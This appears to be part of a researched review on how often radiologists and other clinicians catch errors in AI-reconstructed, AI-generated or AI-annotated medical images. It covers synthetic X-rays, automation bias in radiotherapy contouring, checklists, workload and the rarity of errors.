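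Readers can also fail to recognise AI's involvement even when it has produced the entire image. Some products use a patient's real scans to synthesise an extra series that the scanner never acquired. *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* tested this idea on patients with tumours of the pituitary gland. Two experienced neuroradiologists looked at a mixture of real and synthetic diffusion images and judged most of them to be real. They flagged about 19% of the synthetic images as synthetic, but also about 17% of the real ones, so they could barely tell the two apart.

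In a 2021 experiment for *Discovering Digital Tumor Signatures*, five radiologists tried to tell small patches cut from original liver images from patches that a network had reconstructed. They got 57% right, which is within the 35% to 65% range compatible with guessing.

### Lung scans with lesions added or removed

The most direct evidence about local changes comes from *CT-GAN* (2019), a study of malicious tampering in which researchers used AI to add cancerous-looking nodules to some lung CT scans and remove real cancers from others. Three radiologists each read 100 scans, 70 of them altered. They read 80 without knowing that any had been altered. For the other 20, the researchers told them about the tampering and asked them to find it.

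*Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of AI-generated cancer images, reports that radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added nodules and called 94% of the scans with removed nodules healthy. They spent about 10 minutes on each scan, so haste probably doesn't explain the errors.

Those percentages describe the radiologists' diagnoses, so they don't show whether any radiologist found a nodule odd but still called it malignant. If any did notice something strange, it rarely changed the diagnosis, which is what would affect the patient.

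These numbers may not apply directly to enhancement software. Only three radiologists took part, with two, five and seven years' experience, and the researchers were trying to fool them. A denoiser isn't designed to deceive, and some of its errors may be crude enough to see. But other errors look just as real as the researchers' alterations, and a radiologist who has no earlier scan can't notice that a nodule is missing if she never knew it was there. The results for removed nodules in particular are therefore likely to apply to enhancement software too.

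### Wholly synthetic images

Most recognition experiments use images that AI generated from scratch. In a study by Tordjman (2026), 17 radiologists from six countries read 154 X-rays, half of them real and half generated by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since superseded. At first, they rated each image's quality and gave a diagnosis without knowing what the study was about.

Seven of the 17 radiologists spontaneously recognised that there were AI-generated images in the set. The other ten read 77 fake X-rays each without remarking on it. The widely quoted figure of 41% is the share of radiologists who noticed, as Hall (2026) also makes clear in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, states that "only 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images", which could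 be misread as 41% of the fakes. With only 17 readers, the figure is imprecise, and a true share anywhere from about 22% to 64% would fit the result.

Once the radiologists knew that the set included fakes, they classified 75% of the images correctly, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. They then judged a separate set of 110 chest X-rays, half of them generated by RoentGen, a model built specifically for that purpose, and got 70% right. (The two sets together make up the 264 images cited in the press release.) Years of experience made no difference, but specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists. According to RSNA, the fakes often looked too perfect, with overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and very clean fractures.

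Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh ran a larger test with 182 radiologists, who judged 20 synthetic and 10 real images. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports that they correctly identified 75.0% of the synthetic images and 83.4% of the real ones. EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills* adds an overall figure of 77.8%, which it calls a median. But it is exactly what you get by weighting the other two by the number of images:

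$$\frac{20 \times 75.0 + 10 \times 83.4}{30} = 77.8$$

The percentages look like averages pooled over all the answers, so they don't show how much radiologists differed from one another or the large differences between images. Only 24% of the radiologists recognised the most convincing fake, a head CT, and 43% recognised the next one. The radiologists felt about equally sure of their answers on real and synthetic images, so their confidence was little help in identifying fakes.

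Recognition rates depend heavily on the software and how it presents its images. In a 2021 experiment, *Overcoming barriers to data sharing with medical image generation*, radiologists did no better than chance on chest X-rays of 128 by 128 pixels. At 512 by 512 pixels they got 71% right, because flaws were visible in the larger images. Practice may help too. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism*, nine cardiologists were close to chance on their first attempt to spot synthetic maps of blood flow in the heart, but improved by about 20% on their second. Before the experiment, none of them had heard of the type of network involved.

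### Why a fake X-ray is a poor stand-in for a local error

A radiologist who doubts a fracture in a wholly synthetic X-ray can look for signs of fakery in any other part of the image, such as the spine, the ribs or the lettering. She can't do this when reconstruction software adds a small false lesion to a real brain scan, because the rest of the anatomy is genuine. Any unusual texture the software leaves is of little help either, because it also appears on the correct parts of the image.

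Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, provide some evidence that fakes are harder to recognise when they are based on real anatomy. They had two commercial AI models generate chest X-rays showing disease, either from a text description alone or from a text description and a real, normal X-ray of another person of the same sex and similar age. Four radiologists recognised 56.1% of the fakes made from text alone but only 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray. The models generated the whole image in both cases, so starting from a real X-ray is closer to making a local change but not quite the same.

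The table compares the experiments that report separate results for real and AI images. The difference between the two columns matters more than either figure alone.

| Images | AI images that readers flagged | Real or conventional images that readers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Head CT with AI reconstruction | 77% | 33% |
| Diffusion MRI synthesised from other scans | 19% | 17% |
| Synthetic images from several types of scan | 75% | 17% |
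| Chest X-rays generated from text | 56% | 8% |
| Chest X-rays based on a real X-ray | 34% | 8% |

A radiologist at work has some advantages over the people in these experiments. She may know the patient's symptoms, and she can often check a suspicious spot on another sequence or an earlier scan. Her task also differs from judging whether a whole X-ray is fake, because an enhanced scan may show the tumour correctly and the vessel next to it incorrectly. The rates for wholly synthetic images probably overstate how well a reader would find a local error from the image alone, but they don't measure how much her other information would compensate.

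### What happens when altered images are rare

Synthetic images made up two thirds of the Edinburgh test and 80% of the one by Wang and colleagues. If altered images are much rarer in a hospital, most of the images readers flag there will be unaltered, even if readers perform as well as they did in these tests.

Suppose that one image in 1,000 contains an alteration that matters. This number is invented, since nobody knows the real one. Suppose also that radiologists flag 75% of altered images and correctly pass 83.4% of the others, as in the Edinburgh test. In 100,000 images, the result would be:

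| | Total | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Unaltered images | 99,900 | 16,583 | 83,317 |

Radiologists would catch 75 altered images and miss 25. They would raise 16,658 alarms in the process, of which only about one in 222 would be correct. A department that ordered a repeat scan after each alarm would soon lose the time it had saved by scanning faster.

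The general formula, with sensitivity $Se$, specificity $Sp$ and a share $p$ of altered images, is

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{Se \times p}{Se \times p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)}$$

If one image in 1,000 is altered, specificity would have to rise from 83.4% to about 99.92% for half the alarms to be right. Better sensitivity would hardly help, because even if readers caught every altered image, only about one alarm in 167 would be right at the current specificity.

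The result is very different for software that often makes errors. AiMIFY, the contrast-boosting product from the second section, produced false lesions in 27% of its test cases. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 63% of readers' alarms would be right, and they would be well worth acting on. Whether a general suspicion of AI images is useful therefore depends on the software's error rate, which most hospitals don't know. The calculation also assumes that readers stay as alert as they were in the experiment, which is doubtful when they rarely see an error.

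### Giving the reader something to compare with

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a direct comparison helps radiologists spot fakes. Each radiologist looked again at the fakes she had missed among those based on real X-rays. Each fake now appeared next to a real X-ray showing the same disease, and she had to say which of the two was fake. Across 1,690 pairs, the radiologists chose correctly 82% of the time.

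Guessing would have given 50%, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. If a radiologist recognised the fake in a share $k$ of the pairs and guessed in the rest, then $k + (1-k)/2 = 0.816$, and $k$ is about 63%. That is still a large gain on images she had previously taken for real. But accuracy varied widely between readers, from 61% to 98% on fakes from one of the models.

The radiologists also knew that exactly one image in each pair was fake, which made this test easier than clinical checking. But it was harder in that they couldn't compare the two images rib by rib, as they could with a patient's own original, because the real X-ray came from a different person.

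No published experiment appears to have planted known errors in enhanced scans, given radiologists or technologists the same patient's original, and counted how many errors they caught. The fastMRI radiologists had the originals, but nobody counted the errors they noticed. In the lung CT experiment, the researchers knew where every alteration was, but the radiologists had to judge the altered scans without the originals. None of these experiments tested technologists.

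Researchers usually hide which images AI has produced, which makes it difficult to have readers compare those images with the originals. In *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection*, 16 radiologists rated real and AI-generated brain images one at a time and gave the real ones only marginally higher scores for realism. The researchers also had a measure that depends on comparing each AI image with its input, but found it hard to include in a blinded test with images in random order.

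In a test of catch rates, readers could know which image was the original, as they would in a hospital, provided they didn't know which cases contained a planted error. Researchers could show the unprocessed scan above the enhanced one, plant errors in some cases, and count both the errors readers caught and the false alarms they raised. *Degenerative adversarial neuroimage nets for brain scan simulations* used a similar layout for a different purpose, showing readers a patient's real earlier MRI above two possible follow-up scans and asking which was simulated.

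## Checking automatic labels, outlines and marks: experiments with wrong AI output

If software draws the bladder in the wrong place or reports a fracture in a healthy wrist, the scan itself is unchanged, and the person checking can compare the software's output with it. Errors from reconstruction and enhancement are part of the image, so checking labels should be easier. It is also easier to study, because researchers can often find out which labels are wrong without a separate full scan. Some of their experiments come close to measuring the share of errors that checkers catch.

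People who check labels make an error of commission when they accept something false that the AI put on the image, such as an outline that includes healthy bowel. If they miss something real because the AI left it unmarked, that is an error of omission. Both can result from automation bias, the tendency to favor a machine's output, or lack of output, over other evidence. Researchers first described this bias in aviation and later in medical decision support, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning.

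### Names of structures and views

Names are the simplest labels, but they can be hard to check. A lumbar vertebra looks much like its neighbours, so a radiologist checking the number that software gave it has to count from a landmark such as the sacrum. A transitional vertebra makes that landmark ambiguous, and a scan of the lower back may not reach high enough to count down from the top of the spine instead.

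In fetal ultrasound, software can label the standard planes, the cross-sections on which sonographers take measurements. A sonographer can judge whether a frame shows the right structures. But if the software picked that frame from a longer recording, she has to go back to the recording to see whether it contains a better one.

The experiments below tested outlines and diagnostic suggestions. None deliberately included wrong vertebral levels or ultrasound planes, which usually take more information from outside the image to check.

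### Outlines for radiotherapy

Before radiotherapy, someone has to outline the tumour area and the nearby organs on a scan, slice by slice, so that a planning program can aim the beams at the tumour and spare the organs. AI now proposes many of these outlines, and a radiation oncologist, the doctor in charge of the treatment, corrects them.

In online adaptive radiotherapy, the hospital scans the patient at every session and adapts the plan to that day's anatomy. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, tested how well physicians correct the outlines used in this treatment, using scans of patients with bladder cancer. Two programs transferred the target outline from an earlier scan to a later one, guided by AI outlines of the bladder and rectum. A third method copied the earlier outline unchanged.

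Thirteen physicians corrected the outlines in three sessions. In each session they had up to 100 minutes for ten outlines, and they didn't know which method had produced each one. They saw the later scan next to the earlier one with its reference outline, so they had a good original for comparison.

The researchers didn't invent any errors. They picked 13 patches of the target's surface where the two programs disagreed by more than 5 mm, and worked out the correct position from landmarks nearby, such as the edge of the pubic bone. Then they compared the error before and after correction:

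$$\text{error after} \approx 0.70 \times \text{error before}$$

A boundary that started 10 mm off would still be about 7 mm off after a physician corrected it. The best of the 13 physicians removed 57% of the error, and one removed essentially none. In 151 of 169 comparisons, the program whose boundaries were less accurate before correction still had the less accurate ones afterwards.

The physicians' corrected outlines were biased towards the outlines they started from, which uncertainty about the anatomy can't fully explain. If the boundary had simply been hard to see, the corrected outlines should have been equally far off whichever program the physicians started from. Physicians with at least two years of outlining practice left about 12 to 13 percentage points less of the error than less experienced physicians did.

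Combining all 13 physicians' corrections into a consensus outline barely helped, and about 62% of the error remained. Their mistakes were mostly in the same direction, so averaging cancelled little of the error. A second person is therefore a weaker safeguard when checking the same AI outline than when drawing a new one.

The patches were where the programs disagreed most. Elsewhere on the target, they typically differed by less than 2 mm. The effect on treatment also depends on the safety margin that planners add around the target. With a 3 mm margin, the share of test patches that received less than 95% of the intended dose fell from 38% before correction to 23% after. With a 7 mm margin, it was 8% after correction.

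### Worse than starting from scratch

*Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) included outlines that physicians drew without help, which Guberina and colleagues' study did not. Two oncologists with more than ten years' experience outlined the prostate by hand, and two months later they corrected AI outlines of the same patients. The researchers compared both sets with a reference that three experts had agreed on, using the Dice score, which is twice the volume that two outlines share divided by the sum of their volumes. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

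| Prostate outline | First oncologist | Second oncologist |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn by hand | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| AI outline after correction | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| AI outline before correction | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Both oncologists improved the AI's outline, but neither made it as good as one they would have drawn by hand. On a measure of the largest boundary errors, however, the second oncologist's corrected outlines were slightly worse than the AI's originals (11.8 mm against 9.7 mm). For the bladder and the heads of the thigh bones, which have clearer edges, correcting the AI's outlines worked about as well as drawing by hand, or better.

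Meanwhile, the two oncologists agreed with each other much more, with the Dice score between their prostate outlines rising from 0.78 by hand to 0.89 with AI. A hospital that judged the software by its doctors' consistency would have seen a clear improvement, even though the outlines had moved away from the reference.

Automation bias is one explanation. Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that the oncologists may instead have seen the remaining errors and decided that the outline was good enough. They didn't interview the oncologists about their decisions, so their study doesn't show which explanation is right. The second is reassuring only if the oncologists were right about which errors were harmless.

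*ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, warns that automation bias may be the cause if the same AI model's Dice score keeps rising while staff spend less and less time correcting its outlines. This makes sense if the hospital scores the model against the outlines its staff approve, because an unchanged model will then appear to improve as staff correct it less.

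### Planted errors in automatic treatment plans

The Radiation Planning Assistant, developed at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, outlines organs and plans treatments for hospitals with few specialists. Its developers have run several experiments to test whether staff would catch its errors.

In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, 2023), participants thought they were testing how easy the system was to use and were not told to expect errors. The researchers deleted ten slices from one target outline, leaving gaps visible to anyone scrolling through the scan, and removed one side of another. The first medical physicist caught half the errors. The team then discovered a software bug and started again with five plans, and every physicist missed the gap in the one plan that had missing slices.

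The physicists said they weren't used to being responsible for outlines and found the slice-by-slice report overwhelmingly long. The researchers concluded that this step couldn't serve as a safety check and that radiation oncologists must review the outlines thoroughly instead. That may be right, but the study didn't test oncologists on this task.

Radiation therapists, who position patients and operate the treatment machines, did better in a different experiment. Five of them each checked 15 CT scans with three planted errors. For one error, the software had put the isocentre, the point at which the machine aims its beams, in the wrong place. Four therapists caught all three errors. The fifth pointed out all three aloud but, distracted by her surroundings, approved every scan.

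The therapists had to answer six yes-or-no questions about each scan, including one about the isocentre. The physicists had a long document and a general instruction to check that the outlines looked appropriate. The six questions may partly explain the difference in results, but the errors also differed.

### Do checklists help?

An earlier experiment with the same software tested this more directly. Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, gave participants finished plans, half of which contained an error, such as treatment on the wrong side of the body or a target that didn't match the prescription. Eight physicists checked ten plans in their usual way, then ten more with a 90-item checklist. Most found it too long, so the team cut it to 18 items and tested the shorter version on medical physics residents.

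| Who checked | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Physicists, usual method | 27 of 40 (68%) |
| Physicists, 90-item checklist | 35 of 40 (88%) |
| Residents, usual method | 21 of 40 (53%) |
| Residents, 18-item checklist | 21 of 30 (70%) |

The physicists' improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but they always used the checklist second, after practising on ten plans. The researchers avoided this problem with the residents by randomly assigning each to one method, and the residents' gain was not significant (p = 0.08). That gain may also be smaller than the table suggests, because Nealon and colleagues report an average of 2.9 catches per resident without the checklist, which would make about 23 catches, not 21.

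The hardest error for the residents was a target that didn't match the prescription. None of the residents without the checklist noticed it, and only one of the six with the checklist did. Half of the physicists caught the error without the checklist, and all of them caught it with the checklist. A checklist can remind reviewers to look at a target, but they still have to know what it should look like.

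Most participants took less than half an hour per plan, and they reported that the checklist made no difference to the time.

Hospitals don't rely on one check alone. The paper cites a study by Ford and colleagues in which physicists' reviews of treatment plans caught 63% of errors, but all the checks together caught 97%. Three fully independent checks that each catch 63% would together catch

$$1 - (1 - 0.63)^3 \approx 95\%$$

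This calculation assumes that the checks are independent. If everyone starts from the same AI outline, and it biases them in the same direction, the later checks add less than the calculation suggests.

### Catching everything by doubting everything

*Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) measured both how many errors people caught and how many correct plans they rejected, while the checklist study reports only the first. The researchers gave five physicists 20 automatic plans for prostate cancer. For four of these, they had deliberately entered the wrong safety margin around the target, and the software carried this human error through the rest of the plan.

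Two physicists never commented on the margins and missed all four errors. The other three caught all four, but they also flagged 14, 11 and 6, respectively, of the 16 plans with correct margins.

In half of the plans, the researchers included the answer in the name of the target outline, as "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin". This didn't improve the results, perhaps because people don't expect to find such information in a name.

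Giving the physicists a reference outline with a 5 mm margin didn't help either. Some physicists had recreated the margins in their own planning program, and because two programs can draw the same margin slightly differently, this led to many false alarms. A comparison only works if the checker knows which differences are normal. Radiologists face the same difficulty when they compare a denoised scan with its noisy original.

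In *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*, Temple and Rowbottom found that gross failures were extremely rare in a commercial program for outlining organs in the head and neck. They suggest that experts may soon not need to inspect every case, if hospitals have accurate enough quality checks. Their suggestion is reasonable for gross failures, which are probably also the easiest for another program to detect. It is less convincing for a target boundary that is a few millimetres off, the kind of error the bladder physicians left in place.

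### Suggestions about suspected findings

Someone checking diagnostic software has to decide whether a suspicious spot is really there. The best-known experiment is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. They were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

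Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience protected them only partly. These are mainly errors of commission, because the readers adopted a wrong rating with the mammogram in front of them. Part of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped the readers, so it doesn't show how much worse they did with wrong suggestions than they would have done without AI.

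Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found a much smaller effect in a 2021 online experiment with 40 radiographers and 54 radiography students. The participants decided whether X-rays of the arm and hand showed an abnormality. They then saw a heat map of the areas that had most influenced the AI, followed by its yes-or-no verdict and its confidence as a percentage. The AI was wrong on 9 of the 21 examinations, including an abnormal one that it classed as normal with 99.3% confidence.

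| Correct answers | Before AI | After heat map | After verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographers, AI right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |

Each examination had only two possible answers, so anyone who was right when the AI was wrong had rejected its answer. By that measure, radiographers caught about 64% of the AI's errors and students about 49%. But the radiographers had got 31% of those examinations wrong before they saw any AI output. The AI's mistakes lowered their accuracy by only about four percentage points, and the study doesn't report this drop as significant. The radiographers' 64% is based on just 39 answers.

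Even this poor AI raised average accuracy in both groups. One reason may be that it tended to fail on examinations that people found easier and to be right where they needed help. People and software can correct each other more easily when they make different mistakes.

The heat map was less useful than the verdict. On examinations with an abnormality, overall accuracy fell from 66% to 58% after participants saw the heat map, then rose to 72% after they saw the verdict. A heat map highlights an area without giving a conclusion, and some participants may have abandoned a correct answer after seeing it.

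After seeing the AI's verdict, students said it had changed their minds in 33% of their responses, and radiographers in 19% of theirs. Trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points in both groups, on a scale from 0 to 5. They apparently noticed that something was wrong with the software, but a general loss of trust isn't enough to identify which verdict to reject. The test conditions were far from clinical, since each person saw only three examinations and 43% used a mobile phone.

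In *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation*, McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues (2024) had fourteen radiographers read five examinations with AI help, then read the same five again with AI and a checklist. Three radiographers did worse the second time and none did better. Total correct diagnoses fell from 51 to 47 out of 70, which was not a significant change. The radiographers' confidence didn't change significantly either.

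The researchers used only examinations on which the AI was right, so this null result doesn't show whether a checklist helps people catch AI errors. It does suggest that a checklist may lead a radiographer to abandon a correct answer by prompting them to think again. The radiotherapy checklist was also narrower, listing failures that one particular program was likely to produce, whereas the radiographers' checklist covered bones, joints, soft tissues and artifacts in general, with a section on AI.

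### When one AI marks another AI's image

Hospitals can use one AI to reconstruct a scan and another to look for abnormalities in it. Konovalova, Tolpadi and colleagues (2025) studied this combination on knee MRI in *Improving radiologist detection of meniscal abnormality*. They simulated 8x acceleration, reconstructed the images with AI, and ran a detector that drew boxes around suspected meniscal lesions. Two radiologists each read scans from 30 patients, with and without the boxes.

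| | Lesions missed without boxes | Lesions missed with boxes | False alarms without boxes | False alarms with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist (30 lesions) | 12 | 7 | 11 | 12 |
| Second radiologist (50 lesions) | 4 | 7 | 24 | 17 |

The radiologists' combined sensitivity rose from 77% to 80% and their combined specificity from 88% to 91%. Konovalova and colleagues report this as a significant improvement, but they had only 50 cases and calculate that reliably detecting a gain of 3% would take up to 3,861.

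The two readers' results changed in opposite directions, which the average doesn't show. The boxes helped the first radiologist find five more lesions. The second missed three more than before but raised seven fewer false alarms, which is what you would expect from someone who takes the absence of a box to mean that the meniscus is healthy, an error of omission. The numbers are too small to be sure, and the study doesn't report whether the three extra missed lesions lacked boxes. But many lesions lacked them, because the detector found only about 71% of the lesion areas that radiologists had marked.

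If the reconstruction erases a small tear, the detector has nothing to mark, because it searches the reconstructed image. The radiologist sees a normal-looking meniscus and may treat the absence of a box as a second opinion, although it comes from the same faulty image. If the reconstruction instead creates a false tear, the detector can put a box around it. To check the reconstruction independently, the detector would need data that the reconstruction hadn't altered.

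In this study, the detector did about as well on the better reconstructions as on the full scans, so on average reconstruction didn't add many errors. Its boxes also sometimes helped correct mistakes. In one knee, a radiologist marked a lesion on the reconstructed image but dropped it on the version with boxes, and a later review confirmed that it was an artifact. On the original scans, the boxes helped an expert find 17 lesions that the original annotators had missed.

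Treatment planning is a clearer example of how an early error can undermine a later check. In the study by Court and colleagues, the prostate plans with the wrong margins met their dose requirements because the program measured the dose in the wrong volume. Each plan had to deliver at least 57 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose) to 98% of the target. The median plan appeared to deliver 59.0 Gy, but it delivered only 56.2 Gy to the correct volume and so failed. A physicist who looked only at the dose report would have had no reason to doubt the plan.

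Granstedt and colleagues warn that a hallucination with no effect at first can do harm if someone later uses the same output for a different decision. For example, false texture in the bone marrow could distort software measurements of the marrow.

### What carries over to enhanced images

The physicians who corrected bladder outlines had the new image and the reference side by side, as a radiologist checking an enhanced scan would want, but they still left most of the error in place. Showing the original next to the AI image is therefore unlikely to be enough, especially if the radiologist has already formed an opinion from the AI version.

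One remedy is to have people look at the image before they see the AI's answer, as the Royal College of Radiologists wants trainees to do. Rainey and colleagues suggest that users should get the AI's advice only when they ask for it. Software that marks fractures can easily work this way. A denoiser could too, if the department keeps the unprocessed series and the radiologist opens it first. AI reconstruction inside the scanner may leave no earlier image to look at.

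The catch rates themselves don't carry over to enhanced images. An outline can be slightly or badly wrong, and a doctor can reasonably accept a small error, but a reader either notices that a tumour has been erased or doesn't. In several of these experiments, between a quarter and a half of the AI's output was wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate from a product in routine use.

Checkers in these experiments also had an advantage over many readers of enhanced images, because the errors were still visible in what they were checking. A physicist who misses a gap in an outline can scroll back and find it, but a radiologist can't find a tumour that the software has removed from the image, even with a checklist.

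## Workload, rarity of errors and catch rates

A radiologist in a busy department has little time to compare an enhanced scan with the original, even when the two are side by side. If the software is nearly always right, she also has little reason to think the comparison is worth making. No published study appears to have measured how many enhancement errors radiologists or technologists catch at different workloads, so the evidence is indirect. It comes mostly from studies of radiologists looking for disease and of volunteers looking for rare targets in laboratory tasks.

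### How faster scans add to the reading

Accelerated scanning frees scanner time, which a hospital can use to scan more patients or run more sequences on each one. Either use gives radiologists more images to read.

The AI-processed knee protocol from the first section took 6 minutes and 45 seconds, about half as long as the conventional one. If each patient also occupies the room for another 15 minutes while staff position the knee and prepare for the next person, the scanner could handle about 22 patients in eight hours instead of 17, an increase of about 30%. On ten scanners in routine use, one AI product cut scan time by up to 53% and time in the room by up to 41%. Another cut scan time by up to 27% but didn't substantially reduce time in the room.

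Researchers have hardly studied how much extra reading this creates. If the archive also keeps the unprocessed images, a radiologist who wants to check everything has more patients' scans to read and up to twice as many series per patient.

### Reading against the clock

In a pilot experiment, five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 12 similar scans twice as fast. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 scans to 16 in 60 (p = 0.032). Four of the five radiologists did worse at the higher speed. This is the most direct evidence that hurrying causes errors, but the experiment had only five readers, and work pressure rarely makes radiologists double their speed from one scan to the next.

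The effect looks much weaker when radiologists choose their own pace. *Computed tomographic colonography* compared how long radiologists spent on bowel scans they judged normal with how many polyps they found overall. Those who took 16% longer had a detection rate about 1% higher. Slower radiologists may also be more careful in other ways, so even this small difference may not be due to the extra time.

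Medical Xpress (2023) reports that diagnostic errors in neuroradiology were associated with longer, not shorter, reading times. This is probably because difficult scans take longer to read and are easier to get wrong. Reading time is therefore a poor measure of how carefully someone has checked a scan.

A few extra seconds help people recognise AI-generated images. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people correctly identified 72% of AI-generated images after one second, 77% after five, 80% after ten and 82% after twenty. Their accuracy on real images stopped improving at about five seconds. But these weren't medical images, and the AI had generated the whole picture.

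None of the participants in these experiments compared an enhanced image with its original. That comparison is easier than diagnosis in one respect, because the checker can look for differences without having to recognise every possible disease. But a scan has many slices, and a working denoiser changes all of them. The experiments therefore don't show whether time pressure would reduce catch rates more or less than it reduces diagnostic accuracy.

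### Busy days and long shifts

In *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (2024), Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues looked for a link between errors and workload in more than 250,000 CT and MRI examinations at one US academic hospital. They found 643 errors, more than 90% of them clinically significant.

| Examinations read in the shift | Errors found per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|
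| 19 or fewer | 1.34 |
| 20 to 28 | 1.88 |
| 29 or more | 2.60 |

When the researchers divided the shifts into four groups instead of three, the rate reached 3.03 for shifts of 67 to 90 examinations. They call this 226% higher than the rate for the quietest shifts, but it is 2.26 times as high, or 126% higher. Above 90 examinations the rate fell to 2.07, which they attribute to the small number of such shifts.

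The gap between quiet and busy shifts may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose the dividing lines that separated the groups most clearly. But the study didn't adjust for scan difficulty, and busy shifts probably contain more simple scans, which would hide part of the effect.

A much larger study gives weaker evidence than it seems to. Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, found 4,294 major errors in 2.9 million examinations from a company whose radiologists read scans remotely. Shifts with an error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts.

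But a shift with 200 examinations has ten times as many opportunities for an error as one with 20, even if the radiologist is equally accurate in both. If every examination carried the same small risk, the average size of a shift with an error would be approximately

$$\frac{\text{mean}^2 + \text{SD}^2}{\text{mean}} = \frac{67.6^2 + 60.2^2}{67.6} \approx 121$$

where SD is the standard deviation of the number of examinations per shift. The actual figure was 119. The comparison is therefore about what one would expect if volume had no effect on accuracy at all. Ivanovic and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating errors per examination.

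Hanna and colleagues found that errors occurred on average nine hours into a shift and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. This suggests that fatigue contributes to errors, unless radiologists also read more scans in those hours. The review *Errors in Radiology* cites a study in which trainees on 12-hour night shifts made 29% of their errors in the last two hours, which make up only 17% of the shift.

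Night work seems to affect error rates less than one might expect. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites major error rates of 0.15% by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight for MRI and CT scans of blood vessels. For X-rays, ultrasound and other CT, the rates were 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior doctors corrected slightly fewer emergency reports from the night than from the day, though the difference wasn't significant. The night staff wrote about 20 reports an hour, compared with 26 by day, and the hospital required them to rest before and after their shifts.

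These studies cover errors in reading an image, and the databases would miss many errors in the image itself. The reviewers typically looked at the same scans as the first radiologist, so they couldn't have noticed a tumour that software had erased. The studies can suggest when a radiologist is likely to overlook something, but they can't be used to calculate a catch rate for enhancement errors.

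### Looking for something that is almost never there

People miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which volunteers searching images missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did.

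One explanation is that after many images without a target, people look at less of each one before deciding that nothing is there. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that more than a third of the cancers radiologists miss come from an incomplete search, in which they never look directly at the area around the tumour.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested how the rarity of cancer affects detection by breast radiologists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into a hospital's normal screening work. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Each test case went to one of 14 radiologists. Later, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer.

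| | In normal screening work | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mammograms with cancer | About 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases called abnormal | 20% | 27% |

Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers, so those seven can't have been especially hard to see. The two settings differed in prevalence, and the laboratory readers also knew that they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues reasonably argue that this should have made them less motivated, but people also tend to concentrate when they know they are being tested.

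The radiologists in the clinic missed more cancers but also raised slightly fewer false alarms, which suggests that they needed stronger evidence before calling a case abnormal. A standard measure called d′ shows whether they also became worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of cancers that readers find, $F$ is the share of healthy cases that they wrongly call abnormal, and $z$ converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. If readers only become less willing to call a case abnormal, $H$ and $F$ fall together and d′ stays the same. In this study, d′ was about 1.4 in the clinic ($H$ = 70%, $F$ = 20%) and 1.8 in the laboratory ($H$ = 88%, $F$ = 27%). These estimates are rough because they pool different readers and the difference in false alarms wasn't significant. Still, they suggest that telling the clinic's radiologists to be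 more suspicious would recover only some of the missed cancers.

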